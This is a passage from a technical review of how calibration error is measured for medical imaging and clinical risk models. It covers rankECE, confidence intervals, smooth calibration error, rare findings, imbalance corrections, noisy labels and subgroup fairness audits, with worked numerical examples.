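rankECE = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)

Squaring one patient's error mixes miscalibration with the randomness of her outcome. Multiplying the errors of two patients with nearly the same prediction avoids this, because their outcomes are independent and the randomness averages out over many pairs. If the true frequency is 5 percentage points above the prediction for both patients, the product averages 0.05², or 0.0025.

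Suppose four patients have predictions of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20, and only the last two have the finding. Their errors (outcome minus prediction) are −0.10, −0.12, 0.85 and 0.80. The products of neighbouring errors are 0.012, −0.102 and 0.680, which sum to 0.59, so rankECE is 0.59/4, or about 0.15. This value comes almost entirely from the last product, which is large because both patients had the finding despite low predictions.

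On average, rankECE is never above the squared calibration error and is below it by at most (V + 1)/N, where V is the total amount by which the gap between frequency and prediction rises and falls along the scale. Chatterjee and Barber give the example of a model whose predictions are alternately 20 percentage points too low and too high. If this pattern repeats 25 times along the scale, the squared error is 0.04, but an estimate with five bins can detect at most 0.008 of it. With 1,000 patients, rankECE averages at least 0.019.

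Few medical models will have such a calibration curve. For smoother curves, rankECE is much less precise than the debiased estimator because it uses only neighbouring pairs of patients, whereas the debiased estimator in effect uses every pair in a bin. For a perfectly calibrated model with predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1 across 1,000 patients, the formulas give rankECE a standard deviation of about 0.006, against 0.0008 for the debiased estimator with ten bins. The overconfident model whose observed frequencies run from 10% to 90% has a squared calibration error of only 0.0033. The debiased estimator would usually detect this error with 1,000 patients, but rankECE would need about 19,000 to detect it four times out of five.

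Chatterjee and Barber's comparisons do not show this drawback. They averaged results over 100 repeats, which reveals bias but not how much the estimate from a single study can vary, and they compared rankECE with binned estimates that had no correction for chance. In simulations and on four models that predict whether product reviews are positive, rankECE was closer on average to the reference value than those binned estimates. As a test for any miscalibration, it was about as sensitive as the better kernel-based tests, which compare many more pairs, and it ran far faster.

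### Confidence intervals for squared ECE

An estimate from a few hundred patients needs a confidence interval, and the usual bootstrap does not provide a reliable one. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) constructs one for the debiased squared error. This is difficult because the estimate's random error shrinks in proportion to 1/N for a perfectly calibrated model but only to 1/√N for a miscalibrated one. The method allows for both cases, excludes negative values, and adds 0 to the interval when the estimate is small enough to be consistent with perfect calibration. Taking the square root of each end of the interval gives a range in percentage points.

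In simulations with 100 cases, their 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. Bootstrap intervals contained it much less often when the true error was small. One likely reason is that a bootstrap sample includes some patients more than once. Multiplying a patient's error by the identical error of a copy always gives a positive product, which looks like miscalibration. Two other general methods were reliable but gave much wider intervals.

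Sun and colleagues also applied the method to a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and other data, and estimated its calibration error at 4.5%. The bootstrap interval of 3.0% to 11.3% suggests that the model is miscalibrated, but their own interval of 0 to 8.3% includes zero. A company could truthfully say that its model was indistinguishable from a calibrated one on these data, even though the data are also consistent with an error of eight percentage points.

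The proof behind the interval assumes a smooth calibration curve and predictions that cover the whole scale. The number of bins must also grow with the sample size, fast enough to limit cancellation but slowly enough to keep many patients in each bin. The method does not yet cover the absolute error that most medical papers report.

### Distance from calibration

To avoid the jump, Błasiok and colleagues define the distance from calibration as the smallest average change to the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the opening example, changing 0.499 and 0.501 to 0.5 is enough, so the distance is at most 0.001. Small changes to a model never change this distance much. The distance is also never greater than the true calibration error, because replacing each prediction with its observed frequency is one way to reach calibration.

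Predictions and outcomes alone do not determine the distance. Suppose 500 patients have a prediction of 45% and 500 have one of 55%, and half of each group have the finding. If the model's inputs don't distinguish patients within a group, the only way to calibrate the predictions is to give everyone 50%, an average change of 0.05. If the inputs do identify who has the finding, it is enough to move 25 patients with the finding from 45% to 55% and 25 without it from 55% to 45%. Both groups then match their predictions, and the average change is only 0.005. A measure that uses only predictions and outcomes gives the same result in both cases. Błasiok and colleagues proved that such a measure can at best place the distance between a value and roughly its square.

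Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, proved that computing the calibration distance exactly is NP-hard in general, even with complete knowledge of the patients. This means that no known method is fast enough for every large problem. A fast method exists if all patients count equally and each one's outcome is certain. Otherwise, the distance can be approximated, but the computing time rises very steeply as the permitted error gets smaller.

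An ordinary test set fits the easy case, since each patient counts once and has a known outcome. But the distance computed on it can be far too low, because knowing the outcomes permits the kind of swap in the example above, even if nothing in the records could have identified those patients beforehand. Qiao showed that the number of patients needed for a reliable estimate grows with the number of distinguishable kinds of patient. If every scan is different, that requirement cannot be met. Even ensuring only that the estimate is not too high by more than a chosen margin takes a sample proportional to 1 over the margin cubed, so halving the margin takes eight times as many patients.

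### Smooth calibration error

Smooth calibration error is a practical substitute for the distance. The analyst multiplies each patient's error, y − p, by a weight that depends on the prediction p, and averages the results. Smooth calibration error is the largest average that any permitted set of weights can produce. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* shows that if the weights can be any numbers between −1 and 1, this largest average equals the true calibration error, because the best weights are +1 where the model underestimates and −1 where it overestimates.

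Smooth calibration error adds the rule that the weight may not change faster than the prediction. In the opening example, the weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can then differ by at most 0.002, and the error is about 0.0005 instead of 0.499. For the radiographs, the best weights are −0.3 at a prediction of 0.10, −0.6 at 0.40 and −1 at 0.80, which give an error of 0.009. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds these weights quickly. The number of patients needed to estimate the error to a given accuracy does not depend on how many kinds of patient there are.

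However, smooth calibration error is harder to interpret. It indicates only roughly how far the predictions are from a calibrated set. A value of 0.009 does not mean that predictions are off by 0.9 percentage points on average, and readers cannot compare it with an ECE of 0.024 or judge it by a cut-off for ECE.

For practical use, Błasiok and colleagues recommend two other measures that also track the distance. Laplace kernel calibration compares the errors of all pairs of patients and gives more weight to pairs with similar predictions. Interval calibration uses bins of random width and position and adds their average width to the result. They suggest that anyone who keeps equal-width bins shift all the boundaries by the same random amount and add the bin width to the result. This gives an upper limit on the distance, but ten bins add 0.1, which is more than many ECE values in medical papers.

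Of the measures in the table, only the last two are sure to avoid the jump from 0 to 0.499.

| Method | What it needs | Weakness it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased squared estimator | Bins with at least two patients each | Errors cancel inside bins, and the result can be negative |
| Monotonic sweep | A calibration curve that never falls | Too high for well-calibrated models, and can stop at too few bins |
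| Integrated calibration index | A gradual curve and a choice of smoothing | Counts random wiggles in the curve as miscalibration |
| Cumulative difference | Predictions and outcomes only | Errors in different ranges of prediction can cancel |
| V-ECE | A recalibration method and enough patients to hold some out | Usually too low, especially for squared error |
| rankECE | A curve that is not too erratic | Very imprecise with the sample sizes of most medical studies |
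| Confidence interval for squared ECE | A smooth curve, predictions across the whole scale and suitable bins | Often wide, and including 0 does not prove calibration |
| Distance from calibration | Knowledge of the patients as well as their predictions and outcomes | Hard to compute and often impossible to estimate |
| Smooth calibration error | Predictions and outcomes only | Tracks the distance only roughly and is hard to interpret |

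## Rare findings, several findings and uncertain labels

Even a perfect estimate of the calibration error is little use when a finding is rare, because almost any model gets a good value. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have the finding, a prevalence of 1%. A model that outputs 0 for everyone has a squared error of 1 for each of those 100 patients and 0 for the rest, so its Brier score is 0.01. All its predictions fall in one bin, with a mean prediction of 0 and an observed frequency of 1%, so its ECE is also 0.01. The model misses every case, and Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues (2022), who use the same example in *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, call such a model "virtually useless".

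A far worse model would score nearly as well. The gap in a bin cannot exceed the sum of its mean prediction and its observed frequency, so ECE cannot exceed the average prediction plus the prevalence. If both are 1%, the limit is 0.02. If 100 of 10,000 patients had the finding, a model that gave a probability of 1 to 100 healthy patients and 0 to everyone else would reach that limit, and its Brier score would also be 0.02. Both values easily meet the cut-offs in the Brazilian heart failure study. The scaled Brier score does show that both models are poor, at −0.01 for the previous model and −1.02 for this one, and log loss is infinite for both.

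Chest X-ray researchers often work with rare findings. Mosquera and colleagues reviewed 68 papers from 2019 and 2020, and in 54 of them the less common class made up under a third of the test images. Fifty of those 54 papers used AUROC or accuracy as the main measure, and only 9 considered calibration. AUROC can make a model look better than it is. In the team's own experiments on one dataset, AUROC was similar for oedema (0.91) and fluid around the lungs (0.89), but precision, the share of flagged patients who have the finding, was much lower for oedema. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was 0.05 for oedema and 0.39 for fluid.

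### The balanced Brier score

To stop healthy patients from dominating the score, Mosquera and colleagues recommend the balanced Brier score:

balanced Brier score = mean squared error in patients with the finding + mean squared error in patients without it

Prati and Johari also proposed this sum. Each group counts equally, however small it is, so the model that outputs 0 for everyone scores 1 instead of 0.01.

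Mosquera and colleagues trained a neural network on two large X-ray collections, repeating the training on five random splits of each. By the ordinary Brier score, the network seemed about equally good at every finding. When they scored patients with and without each finding separately, the error for low-prevalence findings was higher among patients who had the finding. They took this as a sign that the ordinary score had hidden poor performance on rare findings.

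However, a perfect model would show the same pattern. If 1% of patients have a finding and nothing in the image reveals which patients have it, the right prediction is 1% for everyone. The mean squared error is then 0.98 in patients with the finding and 0.0001 in the others. A large difference between the groups shows that the finding is rare and hard to detect, not that the probabilities are wrong.

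The more serious objection is that the sum is not a proper score, because reweighting changes which predictions score best. For a patient with a true probability q, at prevalence π, the expected penalty for predicting p is

(q/π)(1 − p)² + ((1 − q)/(1 − π))p²

It is lowest when the odds of the prediction p equal the odds of the true probability q multiplied by (1 − π)/π, where π is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, the multiplier is 99. A patient with a true probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 11 to 1, so the best prediction for her is about 92%.

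The table uses the earlier model, which gave 500 of the 10,000 patients a probability of 10% and the rest about 0.5%. Both probabilities are correct.

| Predictions | Brier score | ECE | Balanced Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 0.0100 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 1% for everyone | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 10% for 500 patients, 0.5% for the rest | 0.0095 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 50% for everyone | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
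| 92% for 500 patients, 34% for the rest | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

By the balanced score, the best predictions in the table are 92% and 34%, although the true frequencies are 10% and 0.5%.

Half the balanced score is the Brier score the model would get at a clinic where half the patients had the finding, if the groups with and without it were otherwise unchanged. At such a clinic, 92% and 34% would be the correct probabilities. The balanced score can therefore help compare how well two models separate the groups, once both models' predictions have been adjusted to a prevalence of 50%. It should not be used to judge the probabilities that patients will receive.

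### How imbalance corrections inflate risks

Many developers balance the training data instead of the score. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested three ways of doing this in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. Undersampling discards patients without the disease until the two groups are equal in size. Oversampling adds copies of patients with the disease. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates new ones by interpolating between similar real patients.

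The study used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, 20% of whom had a malignant one. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without a correction, but the corrected models greatly overestimated the risk of cancer. The calibration intercept, which should be 0, was 0.06 for ordinary logistic regression without correction and between −1.32 and −1.50 for the corrected models. At −1.50, the predicted odds are about 4.5 times too high, so a woman with a true risk of 20% would get a prediction of roughly 53%.

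The formula for the balanced Brier score predicts the size of this error. Making the groups equal multiplies every patient's odds by (1 − π)/π, so the intercept should be about −log((1 − π)/π). The last column of the table gives the intercepts from the ovarian data and from simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues.

| Prevalence in training | Odds multiplied by | Expected intercept | Reported intercept |
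|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower |
| 19% (ovarian tumours) | 4.2 | −1.4 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| 10% | 9 | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | 99 | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |

A model trained on a balanced set thus produces inflated probabilities, which improve the balanced score. An earlier study by Wallace and Dahabreh had concluded that undersampling improved the predicted probabilities for patients with the event, because the Brier score among those patients was lower. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues reply that the lower score means only that the predictions for those patients were closer to 1.

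Developers usually balance the classes because a model of a rare disease flags too few patients. At a threshold of 50%, the uncorrected logistic regression detected only 31% of the cancers, with a specificity of 96%. Lowering the threshold to 19%, the prevalence in the training data, gave about the same sensitivity (around 70% to 75%) and specificity (around 74% to 78%) as a corrected model, without changing any probability. The corrected models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above, so treating nobody would have been better than following them.

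In the simulations, refitting the intercept on the original data removed the overestimation. But balancing had not improved the ranking, so there was little reason to do it. These results are for logistic regression, and van den Goorbergh and colleagues leave neural networks to later work. The electrocardiogram model's average prediction was more than three times the prevalence, which suggests that the problem is not confined to regression.

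### Confidence in the most likely class

Machine learning papers often report a different version, top-label ECE, which uses the probability of the class the model considers most likely for each patient. To compute it, researchers group these probabilities into bins and compare each bin's average with how often the most likely class was correct. Top-label ECE suits a photo classifier that has to name one object, but it ignores the probabilities of all the other classes.

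Kumar and colleagues give the example of a system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. Suppose 1,000 patients get these probabilities, and 500 have a benign tumour, 300 have the aggressive cancer and 200 have something else. Top-label ECE is 0, because the benign tumour is as common as predicted. But the cancer is three times as common as predicted, and the error for that class is 0.20.

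Kumar and colleagues therefore define a second measure, a weighted average of each class's squared calibration error, with weights that reflect how important each class is. A hospital could give the aggressive cancer most of the weight. The choice of measure can change which recalibration method looks best. Kumar and colleagues cite results in which temperature scaling beat a more flexible method on top-label calibration but lost to it on the class-by-class measure.

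When there is only one finding, the two classes are "finding" and "no finding". Top-label ECE then reverses the direction of some errors, as the table shows for the 1,000 radiographs.

| Predicted risk | Observed | Most likely class | Confidence | Correct | Top-label result | Error in the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | No finding | 98% | 98% | Calibrated | None |
| 10% | 15% | No finding | 90% | 85% | Overconfident | Too low |
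| 40% | 30% | No finding | 60% | 70% | Underconfident | Too high |
| 80% | 60% | Finding | 80% | 60% | Overconfident | Too high |

Top-label ECE can also hide errors that a per-finding ECE would show, because predicted risks of 20% and 80% both count as 80% confidence. For example, a model might predict a risk of 80% for 40 patients, of whom 60% have the finding, and 20% for another 40, none of whom have it. It overestimates the risk by 20 percentage points in both groups. The class it rates as more likely is correct for 60% of the first group and 100% of the second. The average is 80%, the same as the confidence, so top-label ECE is 0, while the per-finding ECE is 0.20.

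This kind of cancellation occurs in practice. *CARD* (Dai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for models that outline organs on MRI scans. On one set of prostate scans, its recalibrated model had a top-label ECE of 6.4% and a class-by-class error of 11.2%. With only two classes, prostate and background, the class-by-class error is the same as the ECE for the prostate alone, so merging the two ends of the scale cancelled out over 40% of that error. On heart scans with four classes, an uncalibrated model instead had a higher top-label ECE (6.4%) than class-by-class error (3.3%), probably because most pixels have a probability near 0 for at least two of the four classes and the class-by-class error averages over all four.

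### Averages over several findings

Each finding on a chest X-ray needs its own ECE, just as it needs its own Brier score. Papers often report the average of these values. Suppose a model covers 16 findings, as in *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, and has an ECE of 0.01 for 15 of them and 0.20 for the other. The average is 0.022, which looks excellent, although the probabilities for one finding are off by 20 percentage points on average.

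Rare findings have even less influence on the average Brier score across findings. In the 1% example, replacing the useful predictions with zeros raises the finding's Brier score from 0.0095 to 0.0100. This raises the average over 16 findings by 0.00003, which would be lost in rounding. The average mostly reflects findings common enough to have a high prevalence term.

Pooling all the findings in one set of bins is even riskier, because errors for different findings can cancel. Suppose a model predicts 10% for two findings in every patient, and one is present in 15% of patients and the other in 5%. The pooled frequency is 10%, so the pooled ECE is 0, even though the ECE for each finding is 0.05. Averaging the separate values at least preserves the size of the error.

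A table with one row per finding avoids all these problems. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* lists its results for each condition, followed by the averages. In one column, the average is 66.1, but the values for two neighbouring conditions are 71.7 and 53.6.

### A model that was almost sure, and wrong one time in six

Predictions close to 0 matter even when the event is common, because people respond to them by not checking further. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities, on 19,513 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The dataset's creators had inserted errors into 8,723 of them (44.7%). Jev compared each sentence with the complete original report and estimated the probability that the sentence contained an error.

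Of the 19,513 sentences, 12,377 fell in the lowest of ten bins. Their average predicted probability of an error was 0.4%, but 16.7% of them contained one. Jev's predictions implied 46 errors in this bin, but there were about 2,070. Someone who checked only the sentences with a prediction above 10% would have missed nearly a quarter of all the errors.

The overall ECE was 0.119 and the Brier score was 0.124. The lowest bin accounted for about 87% of the ECE and 85% of the Brier score, so both measures reflected the problem here. However, only a calibration plot or a table of the bins shows which range of predicted probabilities it affected.

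Much of Jev's measured error depends on what counts as an error. The inserted errors included 1,638 typos, wrong words that sound alike and repetitions, and Jev flagged almost none of them. It gave a probability above 50% to only 3% of the typos and to one of the 380 repetitions. Its AUROC was 0.968 for errors of fact, such as a change from left to right, and 0.551 for errors of language. That difference seems reasonable for a model meant to check medical content.

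The low predictions would still be inaccurate without the language errors. Even if every language error that Jev missed was in the lowest bin, nearly 480 errors of fact would remain there. That is more than 4% of the other sentences, over ten times the average prediction.

Huang and colleagues then recalibrated Jev on half of the studies and tested it on the other half. Isotonic regression lowered ECE from 0.124 to 0.008 and the Brier score from 0.127 to 0.103, while the AUROC did not change. The new probabilities fit a dataset in which 44.7% of sentences contain errors. Errors are far less common in real reports, so the recalibrated model would probably overestimate the risk of one there.

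### Why background dominates in segmentation

Segmentation models outline an organ or tumour by giving a probability to every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. A tumour fills a small part of the scan, so tumour voxels are an extreme case of a rare finding. Almost all the other voxels are plainly background, and the model correctly gives them probabilities near 0. These background voxels fall in the lowest bin, where the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency is tiny. Because there are so many of them, they dominate ECE and pull it towards 0.

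Suppose a scan has a million voxels, and the probabilities are off by 20 percentage points in the 10,000 voxels around the edge of the tumour and perfect elsewhere. The ECE is 0.002. Enlarging the scan to include more of the patient's body would lower it further, even if the model's predictions for the tumour stayed the same.

The crowded bin near 0 is also why recalibration lowered ECE only from 0.0156 to 0.0147 in *TwinTrack*, the study of pancreatic tumours.

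One remedy is to leave out most of the background. Brioso, Mondo and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net*, studied a model that outlines the lymph nodes and spleen for radiotherapy. They computed ECE only for voxels within 15 mm of the true or predicted boundary. On 20 test patients, the average ECE was 0.062. Temperature scaling halved it to 0.031 and lowered the Brier score from 0.068 to 0.059 without changing the outlines. This improvement is much easier to see than the one in *TwinTrack*, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to the region alone.

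The score depends on which voxels are included. Dai and colleagues widen the true outline by a fixed margin and ignore everything outside it, so if the model confidently marks a second prostate far from the real one, that mistake does not count. Brioso and colleagues would count it, because they also include the area around the predicted boundary. However, their method scores two models on different voxels if the models draw different outlines. This doesn't affect their comparison before and after temperature scaling, because both sets of probabilities give the same outline.

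Choosing the region by the true outline can also make correct probabilities look wrong. Suppose 1,000 scans each contain one faint spot that the model gives a 10% probability of being a tumour, and 100 of the spots are tumours. The model is perfectly calibrated. But if the analyst keeps only the areas around true tumours, the 900 harmless spots are excluded and the observed frequency among the rest is 100%. A region that the analyst can draw without knowing which spots are tumours, such as the whole pancreas with a margin, would avoid this problem.

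### When readers disagree

All these calculations treat the recorded label as the truth, but in imaging the label is often one person's opinion or a computer's summary of it. Mosquera and colleagues used two collections whose labels had been extracted by software from radiologists' written reports, and they left out the labels marked "uncertain" in one of them. This is common and convenient, but it means the model isn't tested on the images that radiologists found hardest to judge.

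Another approach is to collect several opinions. In the data for *TwinTrack*, five experts outlined each pancreatic tumour. The official measure is the average of five ECE values, one calculated against each expert's outline.

That average can favour a model that predicts the majority's label with complete certainty. Suppose three experts always mark a certain kind of voxel as tumour and two never do. A prediction of 60% matches the share of experts who see a tumour, but it is 40 percentage points away from each of the first three and 60 from each of the other two, so the averaged ECE is 0.48. A prediction of 100% has no gap for three experts and a gap of 100 points for two, which gives a lower average of 0.40. The 60% prediction is penalised because the experts differ consistently, and no single probability can match all of them. If each expert instead marked 60% of such voxels, the same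 prediction would get an averaged ECE of 0.

*TwinTrack* recalibrates the model to the share of experts who mark a voxel, using 40 scans. On 64 test scans, this gave a lower averaged ECE than fitting the model to a single expert (0.0147 against 0.0209). A clinician can read the result directly, because 60% means that about three in five experts would draw the tumour there, not that a biopsy would find cancer there 60% of the time. If experts tend to miss the edge of a tumour, a model calibrated to their opinions will miss it too.

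### Labels that are themselves probabilities

Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, proposes a measure for labels such as a radiologist's statement that she is 70% sure a tumour is malignant. The calculation is the same as for binned ECE, except that the average label in each bin replaces the observed frequency:

SMECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |average probability label in bin k − mean prediction in bin k|

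SMECE equals ECE when every label is 0 or 1. In the last example, using the share of experts as the label gives a SMECE of 0 for a prediction of 60%, which avoids the odd result of averaging over readers.

Leznik argues that ECE is the wrong measure for such labels and that more data cannot fix the problem. In one experiment, a model that predicted every true probability exactly had an ECE of 0.1151 however large the sample was. This happened because the labels were rounded, so every case with a true probability above 50% got the label 1. All patients with a 70% probability were therefore labelled 1, and a correct prediction of 70% seemed 30 percentage points too low. If the labels had been biopsy results, about 70% of those patients would have had cancer and, as Leznik acknowledges, ECE would have approached 0 as the sample grew. Leznik also suggests that ECE penalises a correct prediction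 of 51% for its distance from a single outcome of 0 or 1, but that would be true only if each bin contained one patient.

The experiment is still a good reason not to round labels to yes or no before checking calibration when a team has the share of readers who reported a finding or the readers' stated confidence.

SMECE is limited because it measures agreement with the labels, whether or not they are accurate. If a radiologist gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of cancer and biopsies find it in 50, a model that copies her estimates has a SMECE of 0 against her labels but an ECE of 0.20 against the biopsy results.

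### Labels that are sometimes wrong

When there is a true answer and readers sometimes get it wrong, the errors bias ECE in a predictable way. Suppose a reader correctly marks 90% of patients who have a finding and wrongly marks 5% of those who do not. Among patients with a true frequency m, she will mark a share of

0.05 + (0.90 − 0.05) × m

The table shows the result, along with the share marked by a majority of three such readers who make their mistakes independently.

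| True frequency | Marked by one reader | Marked by a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 49.0% |

Label errors distort calibration measurements most when a finding is rare. At a true frequency of 1%, about 85% of the findings marked by one reader are false alarms, and a perfectly calibrated model appears to underestimate the risk almost sixfold. Using three readers greatly reduces the error, but the frequency in the labels is still 70% too high. A larger test set makes the estimate of this frequency more precise but does not correct the bias.

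*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* corrects for this by reversing the formula. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from each label and divides by the difference between the two rates. A mark from this reader then counts as (1 − 0.05)/0.85 = 1.12, and the absence of one as −0.05/0.85 = −0.06. Neither value is a possible probability, but at a true frequency of 10% the corrected labels average exactly 0.10. The method then bins the corrected labels and computes ECE as usual. The correction increases random error, because dividing by a number below 1 magnifies chance differences. For a poor reader with rates of 60% and 20%, it would multiply them by 2.5.

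The readers' error rates are usually unknown. The paper shows how to estimate them from two readers, without any true labels. The analyst splits the patients into those with low and high predictions and records how often, in each group, the first reader marks the finding, the second does, and both do. This gives six frequencies for six unknowns, namely two error rates for each reader and the prevalence in each group. The equations have a single solution if prevalence differs between the groups and each reader marks the finding more often when it is present. With three or more informative readers, splitting the patients is unnecessary.

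In tests on partly artificial data, the corrected ECE stayed close to the value computed from true labels. Recalibrating a model to uncorrected labels sometimes made its true calibration worse.

The main weakness is the assumption that readers make mistakes independently and equally often in easy and hard cases. Two radiologists are likely to miss the same faint nodule. An analyst using the equations would then count their agreement as evidence that both are right, and underestimate how often they miss the finding. The model may also give hard cases mid-range probabilities, and the readers' error rates would then vary with the predicted probabilities that the analyst is checking.

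*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes a simpler assumption for top-label ECE, that the recorded class is wrong with a fixed probability ε and that each of the other classes is equally likely to replace the right one. With two classes and an ε of 10%, a model that is right 95% of the time agrees with only 86% of the labels, so a correct confidence of 95% looks nine points too high. The method recovers the 95% from the 86%. It needs only the average label error rate in each bin, which is easier to estimate than whether any particular label is wrong.

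Equal rates of missed findings and false alarms are implausible for a rare finding. If 1% of patients had the finding, and labels were wrong for 10% of those with it and 10% of those without it, 10.8% of patients would be recorded as having it, and more than nine in ten of those records would be false. Radiologists who made that many false alarms would soon notice, so it is safer to assume separate rates for the two kinds of error.

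## Comparing patient groups, hospitals and test sets

Even with correct labels, ECE values from different patient groups are hard to compare, because chance adds more to ECE in small groups. *Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis* (Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues, 2023) showed how this can produce misleading results in a fairness audit, which checks whether a model works equally well for different groups.

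### An apparent gap between light and dark skin

Ricci Lara's team trained a neural network to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection of 2,298 photographs from 1,373 patients. Specialists had recorded the skin tone for 1,494 of them, and about 20 times as many photographs showed light skin as dark. The team divided the data into training, validation and test sets in 25 ways, keeping each patient's images in the same set, and trained a new network for each split.

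The network separated malignant from benign lesions about equally well in both groups, but several calibration measures, including ECE, were better for light-skinned patients. The team then discarded light-skinned cases at random until the two groups were the same size, and the differences disappeared. They also compared the full light-skinned test set with a smaller sample drawn from it. Most of the calibration measures differed significantly between the two, although the network and the kind of patient were the same.

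With the same bins and similar predictions, the part of ECE due to chance is about 4.5 (√20) times as large in a group one-twentieth the size. A five-fold split of the 1,494 photographs would put about 285 of light skin and 14 of dark skin in each test set. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model with a Brier score of 0.15 could have an average ECE of about 0.06 on the light-skin photographs and 0.26 on the dark-skin ones.

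### Checking the explanation on simulated cases

A gap that disappears after images are discarded may still be real, because real differences are also harder to detect in a smaller sample. Ricci Lara and colleagues therefore simulated a million cases with known true probabilities and either left the predictions unchanged or distorted them slightly or severely. In each of 100 random splits, they computed the measures on the whole test set and on samples as small as a tenth of it.

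For the undistorted predictions, ECE rose as the sample shrank, although the true error was always 0. The equal-mass version of ECE and the maximum calibration error also rose. The effect was weaker for slightly distorted predictions and weakest for severely distorted ones, where real miscalibration made up most of the ECE. Recalibrating a model therefore makes comparisons of its ECE between groups less trustworthy, even though it is good for patients.

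Two other measures barely changed with sample size. They show how much Platt scaling, fitted on the validation set, lowers the Brier score and log loss on the test set. Both are plain averages of score differences, so chance errors in opposite directions can cancel.

These measures can understate miscalibration in dark-skinned patients because the team fitted one Platt curve to all patients, most of them light-skinned. Suppose there are 20 times as many light-skinned patients, and the predictions are right for them but 10 percentage points too low for dark-skinned patients. The curve would raise everyone's prediction by only about half a point. This would lower the Brier score for dark-skinned patients by about 0.001, whereas fully correcting their predictions would lower it by 0.01, so the measure would miss about nine-tenths of the miscalibration. Fitting a separate curve for each group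 would avoid this, but it needs more dark-skinned patients than most collections have.

### What equal sample sizes cost

In *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) warn that cutting every group to the size of the smallest can greatly reduce statistical power. For a simple average, such as the difference between mean prediction and prevalence, discarding 19 of every 20 patients in the larger group makes the confidence interval for the gap between groups 38% wider. Restoring the original width would take almost twice as many patients in each matched group. An analyst can recover much of the lost precision by drawing many subsamples from the larger group and averaging their ECE values, but the size of the small group still limits precision.

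Matching also leaves both ECE values too high and can make a real difference between them look too small. In the earlier example of a bin with 100 patients and a true frequency of 20%, true gaps of 0 and 4 percentage points produced average measured gaps of 3.2 and 4.7. Two groups with these true gaps would appear to differ by 1.5 points on average, instead of 4.

Matching sample sizes is not enough to make ECE comparable between groups if prevalence differs. At the same sample size, the part of ECE due to chance is about 1.6 times as large for predictions near 40% as for predictions near 10%.

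The skin-lesion result therefore shows that the original gap was poor evidence of unfairness. But a dozen or so photographs per test set are too few to show whether the network was equally well calibrated for dark-skinned patients.

### Measures for comparing groups

Other work supports the explanation. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) argues that a calibration measure for comparing groups should not depend on sample size, prevalence or discrimination. It confirms that ordinary ECE is biased and finds that combining the debiased squared estimator with a search for a suitable number of bins reduces both bias and variability more than either method alone. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) include an estimator of this kind in *meval*, a free toolbox for comparing subgroups, and call ECE "ill-suited for subgroup comparisons".

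Smooth calibration curves have the same problem. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) shows that if two groups have the same true integrated calibration index, the smaller group tends to have the higher estimate. At one point on the paper's example curve, the true error was 0.010 but the estimate averaged 0.025.

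The correction that removed the most bias in their tests shrinks the whole estimated error curve by a single factor. They choose the factor so that the shrunken curve plus chance error would, on average, produce the observed index. If chance alone could explain the index, the corrected value is 0. When there was little bias to remove, the correction could make the estimates slightly less accurate.

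*KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, computes each group's ECE with both equal-width and equal-mass bins and reports whether the two agree. This shows when a result depends on the type of bin. Group size still affects the comparison, because smaller groups have larger chance errors with either type.

A simpler remedy is to keep the sign of the error. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) averages prediction minus outcome in each subgroup and reports a confidence interval. Because the method doesn't take absolute values, a small subgroup has a wider interval but no upward bias. The method looks for miscalibrated subgroups in one sample and tests them in another, to avoid reporting chance patterns as findings. Errors in opposite directions can still cancel within a subgroup.

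Searching for subgroups takes a lot of data. Methods with guarantees for many subgroups typically need at least tens of thousands of samples, according to *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a paper on skin cancer detection. The paper describes a cumulative test that needs fewer samples and covers every subgroup in the audit data.

No calibration measure can correct for checking predictions against the wrong outcome. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* gives the example of an algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, whose scores were approximately calibrated for healthcare costs across racial groups. Black patients incurred lower costs than other patients who were equally ill, so the scores understated their health needs, which an audit against costs alone could not reveal.

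### What changes at a new hospital

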